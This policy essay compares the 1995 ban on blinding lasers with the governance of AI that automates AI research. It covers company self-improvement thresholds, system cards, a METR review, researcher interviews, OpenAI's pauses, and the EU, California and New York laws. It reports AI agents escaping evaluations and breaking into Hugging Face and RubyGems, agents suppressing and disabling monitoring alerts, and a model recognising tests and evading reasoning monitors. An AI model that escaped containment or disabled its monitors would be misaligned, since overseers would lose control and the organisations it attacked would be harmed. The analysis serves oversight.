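By the 1980s armies routinely used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong enough beam can also burn the retina from far away, silently and without warning. Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the negotiations, recounts this history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996).

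The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on how blinding lasers worked, what they did to the eye, and whether blindness was worse than other wounds. In 1994 it published a short brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Many governments stayed indifferent until the spring of 1995, when Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use.

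Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the United States had at least five laser weapons in prototype form. One was the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the Army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. In January 1995 the American delegate told a preparatory meeting that a protocol on blinding lasers was not "advisable", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Pressure from campaigners and 51 members of Congress helped change the government's position. On August 31 the government approved a contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers, and the next day the defense secretary, William Perry, announced support for a ban on using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently.

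States adopted the protocol six weeks later, and it came into force in July 1998. The ICRC called it the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets. That is only roughly true, because Britain had put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war.

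### What the protocol forbids and allows

Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", or to transfer such weapons to anyone. Unenhanced vision means sight with the naked eye or with glasses or contact lenses.

Delegates argued at length about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. Britain preferred "primarily". The United States said the word covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions. At the ICRC's urging, delegates wrote the American reading into the text, so the ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several.

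The negotiators had less success in defining blindness. The protocol requires a serious disability, which it equates with vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person can't see at 20 feet what others see at 200. A specialist told delegates that this test measures blur and suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway, so that people could establish whether someone had broken the rule. One added that its weapons designers needed a number to work with. Compute thresholds for AI involve the same compromise, accepting an imperfect measure in order to have a number that people can check.

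Much remained legal:

- Armies may still use lasers to find targets, guide bombs, destroy sensors or dazzle people temporarily.
- If a legitimate laser happens to blind someone, the ban does not apply, though states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid this.
- A laser may burn a person to death, an anomaly that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* criticises.

The protocol also exempts incidental blinding by lasers "used against optical equipment". A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call this blinding incidental, but the wording makes it easy to claim that it is.

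The protocol also does not stop a state from making and storing blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal that states should at least consult one another about compliance also lapsed for lack of time.

### Why armies left the weapon alone

On October 5, 1995, the day delegates settled the text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the rifle-mounted laser programme. The protocol's wording did not require this, because the Army had always described the weapon as a device for attacking optics. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser too. By March 2025 the protocol had 111 parties, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) wrote that no party had violated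 it and that no state had used such a weapon in armed conflict.

In one borderline incident in February 2023, the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of blinding some of its crew with a laser, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). The effect was temporary and the two countries were not at war, so this probably did not violate the ban on blinding lasers. Because there are no inspections, nobody knows much about what armies have in storage.

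Campaigners give much of the credit to stigma. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published in 2015 to support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggests that stigma influenced even states that never joined the treaty. Stigma probably mattered in 1995, when the Pentagon gave up a weapon it had just ordered. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people have abhorred chemical weapons for a century, and Syria's government used them anyway when it found them useful.

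Low military value probably explains more. By some estimates, the United States had spent over $400 million on these lasers without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the programmes and concluded that the weapons would add little on a battlefield full of longer-range smart weapons. Even against a sniper, the beam would have to line up exactly with the scope.

Armies also had substitutes. Crootof points out that a dazzling laser, which blinds people only temporarily, can often achieve the same military aim. States gave up little by agreeing to the ban, and they knew exactly what they were giving up.

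Another reason is that the weapons would have been easy to copy. The ICRC said one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would be targets. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince militaries that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon.

### How much of this applies to AI

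Crootof combined two historical studies into a list of 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and found that only one, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch replies, in effect, that the more revolutionary a weapon is, the greater the need to ban it. That may be true, but it doesn't make states more likely to agree to a ban or obey it.

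AI research automation is not a weapon, so conditions such as whether it causes needless suffering don't apply. The conditions that do apply mostly count against a ban. The automation is very useful, and METR thinks it has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Companies have already built it into their daily work, whereas armies had not done this with blinding lasers when they were banned. AI assistance with a person approving each step is a possible substitute, but a company that skipped the approvals could move faster.

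Stigma against self-improving AI would also be harder to create. The ICRC could show people what blinded soldiers looked like, but an automated experiment looks like ordinary office work. An accident might change this, but by then it could be too late to act.

If rivals can match any lead within months by copying, a leading company might prefer that nobody race ahead. But if automated research speeds up further research, the leader could expect its advantage to grow, and would have less reason to accept a ban.

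Wording borrowed from the laser protocol would not work well either. Hardly any frontier model is "specifically designed" for AI research in the French sense of having no other use. In the American sense, which requires only that AI research be one of the model's intended functions, the phrase would cover almost any model that companies build partly to help their own engineers. Human Rights Watch proposed limiting research on autonomous weapons only if the technology has no other use or is explicitly intended for such a weapon. A similar rule for AI research automation would leave most of that work unrestricted.

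The general purpose criterion looks more promising, because a law could forbid AI systems from developing better AI except for permitted purposes, such as safety research. But these purposes are hard to tell apart. The Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models were doing safety research, but the same agents on the same chips could have been making training cheaper. Even the method they produced has both uses, since a better way to supervise a strong model is also a better way to train one.

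An inspector of AI research would learn less from type and quantity than a chemical weapons inspector does. The Convention lets a state hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes, which is enough to test gas masks but too little for a major war. A similar cap on computing for safety research could block useful work, because some of it requires the most capable models. A small amount of computing is also less reassuring than a small amount of a chemical, because a company can apply what it learns from one small experiment to its largest training run. An inspector would have to look at what researchers were trying to find out, which is much harder to check than the contents of a storage tank.

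Separating a broad ban from a changeable list would transfer better to AI. A legislature could define the forbidden activity once, in general terms, and let a regulator revise the list of models and companies that must report. The regulator would have to revise it quickly. The Novichok amendment took almost 17 months to take effect after the OPCW council recommended it. If the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every four months, it would grow nearly twentyfold in that time.

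## Company thresholds for AI that does AI research

The leading AI developers have each published thresholds for AI that does AI research, and they judge for themselves whether their models have reached them. A company can also rewrite its rules at any time, without waiting for states to agree. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the lower of its two self-improvement thresholds, and released the model with extra safeguards.

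### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these thresholds are part of if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model shows a certain ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place and will hold the model back until they are ready.

METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish thresholds. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, so the approach has much in common with the sliding scale that biologists agreed on at Asilomar.

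If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about when or whether a danger will arrive. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research loses nothing by promising to be careful if it does. But this also makes the promise easy to make. The difficulty comes later, when a company has a valuable model ready and has to decide whether the condition has been met.

The commitment also depends on testing often enough. If a company tests its models every six months, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A company that wants its safeguards ready in time therefore has to act well before a model reaches the threshold.

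OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

### What the thresholds measure

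OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement date from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's wording below comes from its September 2025 framework. Anthropic replaced its thresholds in February 2026.

| Framework | Lower or first threshold | Higher or second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
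| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | AI that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Ability to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in high-stakes fields | None |

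Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, and others concern whether research has already sped up. A company can test a model's abilities before using it widely, but it can observe an acceleration only after it has begun.

The second test for OpenAI's Critical level could signal the danger late. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model taking only four weeks. If "several months" means four, the company would make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before confirming that it had crossed the line. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and intends the test for a superhuman research scientist to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum essay from May 2026, argues that OpenAI never explains how such an agent differs from today's models, which are already superhuman at some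 narrow tasks.

Google DeepMind's first threshold has a similar problem. The lab reported in October 2026 that its progress was steady, which would keep it below the threshold however much of its code AI writes. That makes sense if the danger is speed, but less sense if the danger is that people no longer understand or control the research, because AI could take over most of the work without changing the pace of progress.

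Anthropic's 2024 policy was unusual because it set a numerical threshold for acceleration. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, a measure that combines more computing with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35). METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before sounds close to this, but METR used benchmark scores and a later comparison period, so people can still disagree about which measurement counts.

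### How the companies changed their promises

The frameworks have become more detailed since 2023, but in several places the companies have also given themselves more room.

In its first major revision, in April 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and added research categories for abilities such as concealing capabilities, evading safeguards or resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Now it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. This exception is arguably reasonable, because holding back a model adds little safety if everyone can already use an equivalent, but it also lets the least careful company weaken everyone else's promise.

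Google DeepMind made its acceleration threshold vaguer. The February 2025 version gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example, but the September version refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders can no longer check a measured speed-up against a figure.

Anthropic made the biggest change. It had originally committed to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considers its commitment to safe scaling unchanged and believes its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. That may be right, but a promise to pause is most useful when a company's confidence in its guardrails is mistaken.

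In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework too. Axios noted that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

### Why GPT-6 Astra was Critical in one category and below High in another

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI put Astra below even the High level in self-improvement.

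For cybersecurity, OpenAI could test Astra on something close to the Critical threshold itself. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without offering any ideas. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the browser build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

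The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest real-world challenges, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the Critical label, which seems appropriately cautious given what its own experts had seen.

For self-improvement, OpenAI used five tests, all of them shorter or smaller than real frontier research:

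- finding and fixing 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken its researchers hours to days
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip
- improving an existing open model in five hours on a single chip
- solving 72 machine-learning competition problems

Astra did well at writing low-level code and beat its predecessor at speeding up training. OpenAI cautions that the training task doesn't show an ability to design and run training at frontier scale. OpenAI's written discussion compares only the debugging test result with an indicative threshold for High, and Astra's score of 78.05% was below it.

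That score corresponds to 32 bugs out of 41. If we treat these as a random sample of the bugs researchers run into, the usual margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Swapping a few bugs for others could therefore move a model across a nearby threshold. OpenAI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or longer runs might reveal more.

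The bigger weakness is that the High threshold depends on whether the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would, not on how well it debugs. Within a week of the system card, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). On its face, that gives each researcher the equivalent of three assistants. OpenAI could fairly reply that three days of routine work are not the same as a skilled colleague, but evidence about how much the agents help its staff bears more directly on this threshold than a debugging score does.

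OpenAI also lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement, although SecureBio checked Astra's biological abilities and Irregular checked its hacking. The May essay had made the same complaint about an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and argued that companies with so much money at stake shouldn't certify themselves. This seems to be the most useful criticism of OpenAI's system, because an outsider could examine staff surveys and records of AI use as well as test scores.

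OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, eleven weeks after Astra's system card. OpenAI concluded that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the High threshold for self-improvement, while its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met the threshold earlier.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, but doubted that its added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make future threshold decisions harder to trust.

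### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, review that argument in May with access to some non-public material.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

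A small survey can miss a sizable minority even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 18% of all its researchers could still have said yes. If those researchers use the model most skilfully, their view matters more than the average.

METR also found that Anthropic had focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before that point. This is a serious omission for any threshold based on replacing people, because a lab where AI makes every researcher five times as productive might be more dangerous than one where it has fully replaced a few junior staff.

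METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence was available by May. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic hadn't shown this.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR reviewed the expected changes. This is a good result for voluntary review. But the model was already in use, and METR reached its verdict partly because nothing had visibly gone wrong. A company won't have that kind of evidence when it has to decide about a new model, and the absence of public reports of problems reveals little about research inside a company.

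### Researchers disagree about red lines

People who build AI are unsure whether fixed thresholds are a good idea. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. People who agree to talk about automated research probably take it more seriously than those who don't reply, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how common those views are.

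The paper reports that 20 of the 25 researchers identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. (*Comprehension Audits* had said that 14 called it a serious or primary risk.) The interviewers then asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw practical problems.

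Astra's debugging score illustrates the worry that a concrete red line may not match the real danger. "Fully automated research" is worth worrying about, but people could argue for months about whether it has happened. A score on 41 bugs can be checked quickly, but a model could pass the test without being able to plan a research programme, or fail it while speeding up everything else.

Another objection was about timing, and it raised the Collingridge dilemma again. One researcher worried that early red lines could "handicap beneficial development", while late ones would be useless when people needed them. Another expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A rule that leaves no room for judgement will sometimes be wrong, but it's harder for a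 company under pressure to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

The researchers agreed much more on transparency. According to the paper's abstract, almost all of them favoured measures based on it, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more visibility into internal deployment. Only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, though often without being asked. Many of the researchers could support both, so the interviews don't show a general preference for reporting over limits.

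They have a strong reason for wanting visibility. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected them to keep it internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government. If the ten are right, the public could miss the most important threshold crossings. But transparency only lets people see that something is happening, and somebody still has to decide when to stop it.

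### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026, but incidents and hacking ability prompted it, rather than the self-improvement threshold.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside experts asked whether this already met the Critical standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if it didn't, OpenAI "needs to say much more about what's going on". OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have Critical abilities, and confirmed it at the start of September.

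OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes what the company had done in the meantime. Right after the break-in, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while strengthening its defences. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while testing smaller ones.

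OpenAI also created an if-then rule that works on a much shorter timescale. It aims for its automated monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In one respect this is a better design than the self-improvement threshold, because doubt leads to a pause. But monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It also relies partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown this isn't always an accurate account of their goals.

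A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access for frontier training.

These pauses are evidence that a leading company will make real sacrifices when it sees a concrete failure. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because a model had become too good at AI research, since OpenAI is trying to build models that excel at it. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Two weeks earlier, its chief scientist had published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026),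 which has a section on pacing recursive self-improvement, and Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown. Building an automated researcher may be compatible with a slowdown, but only if OpenAI can slow down without letting someone else take the lead.

### Slowing down together

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so the companies have started to talk about pacing development together. According to Axios, all the frontier developers have signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

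US antitrust law generally lets a company delay its own product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs may be illegally depriving customers of better products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had argued that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

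The allegation looks weak, because saying in public that a slowdown would be good is very different from agreeing to one. The suit could still discourage the conversations that matching thresholds would require. OpenAI and Google would face fairly little legal risk if each decided separately to halt at full automation, but much more if they met to agree on a common test and a common halt. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety methods, but a joint halt would probably need clearer permission.

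On September 29, companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title doesn't imply a rule about superintelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

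Outside auditors could fill the gap in Astra's system card, if their work includes self-improvement and they get the access that METR had at Anthropic. But each company will hire its own, which gives an auditor a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

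## Enacted laws: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union, California and New York have each turned some of AI companies' voluntary promises into law. None of these laws limits how far a developer may automate its own research. California's law clearly applies to models that a company uses only internally, and New York's will too when it takes effect in January 2027, but both mostly require the company to report on itself. The EU's law carries much larger fines, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model before release.

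### What the EU's law covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. These developers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

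The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the text as it stood in July 2026, also lets the Commission designate a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable or influential. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the technology.

European lawmakers did consider self-improvement in the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110* lists models "'self-replicating' or training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. This wording fits an AI that trains a separate successor, a case that narrower definitions of self-improvement leave out. It fits less well if AI does most of the research but people still launch the training run.

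The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, has more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and the Code says it could come from AI that creates or improves other AI by itself. The capabilities that signatories must consider include automating AI research, but they define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so the Code sets no fixed point at which they must stop.

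### Whether it covers a model before release

The AI Act is mainly a product law, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, according to an annotated copy of *Recital 112*. Another recital exempts companies that use their own models purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

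The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Two other recitals support this, since they would make little sense if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. Under *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they can learn this before training starts. *Recital 114*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release.

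Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

The Commission's view is convincing for a model that a company plans to sell, but less so for one it plans to keep. If a lab trains one model only to run its experiments, then uses it to build a second model that it sells, the Act clearly covers the second. The first model matters most for recursive self-improvement, but to show that the Act covers it, the Commission might have to argue that a model that does AI research is essential to the product it helped to build. That argument is reasonable, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

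The Commission's strongest powers would also do little here. Since August 2 it has been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but it can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. Fines would still work, and can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million.

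### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The dispute matters now because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

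As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. They thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such research.

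The Commission already seems to assume that at least one of the Act's duties applies during testing. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If the Commission is right about testing, the same reasoning would probably cover agents that do AI research inside a company. But the case also shows how much the Act relies on companies to report their own failures.

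Checking their answers will take staff as well as legal powers. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or shut down one model and use another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a problem is solved. OpenAI has since done this voluntarily for its frontier training.

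### California requires reports on internal use

California's law, in force since January 2026, is clearer about internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

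A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it handles models that might get around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

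These duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which does not mention AI research. The risk must be that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
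- evade the control of its developer or user.

Self-improvement could count under the last of these, but only if the company foresees a specific disaster. A company could hand all its research to AI, gradually stop understanding the results, and still conclude that it had no catastrophic risk to report.

The rules on incidents also set a high bar. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused none of these, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it was the fourth kind. That kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California sues OpenAI,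 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions OpenAI's discovery, reported in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is a closer match, though people could still argue about whether the agents had deceived anyone.

SB 53's most useful feature may be that it makes a company's own framework binding. If a framework includes a threshold for automated research, the state can penalise a large developer that ignores it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of penalties also gives companies a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

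Nobody inspects the companies either. The advocacy group ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices that nobody reviews the AI's training code would have to rely on older laws.

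The revenue test creates another gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model above the compute threshold and use it only to build a better one. If it sold nothing, it might have no revenue, so it would not have to publish a framework or assess internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### What New York changed

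New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. After negotiations, lawmakers replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date.

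The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute and revenue tests and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a research model that a lab kept entirely in California.

The RAISE Act is stricter in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. A company that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with that office. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and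 the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The new office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. This may be the most important difference for self-improving AI, because the office could perhaps ask for some of the 14 measures of research automation that Chan and colleagues proposed without needing another law. It can also charge large developers for its running costs, so it should depend less on the state budget than most regulators do.

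| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Does it reach a model that the developer never releases? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
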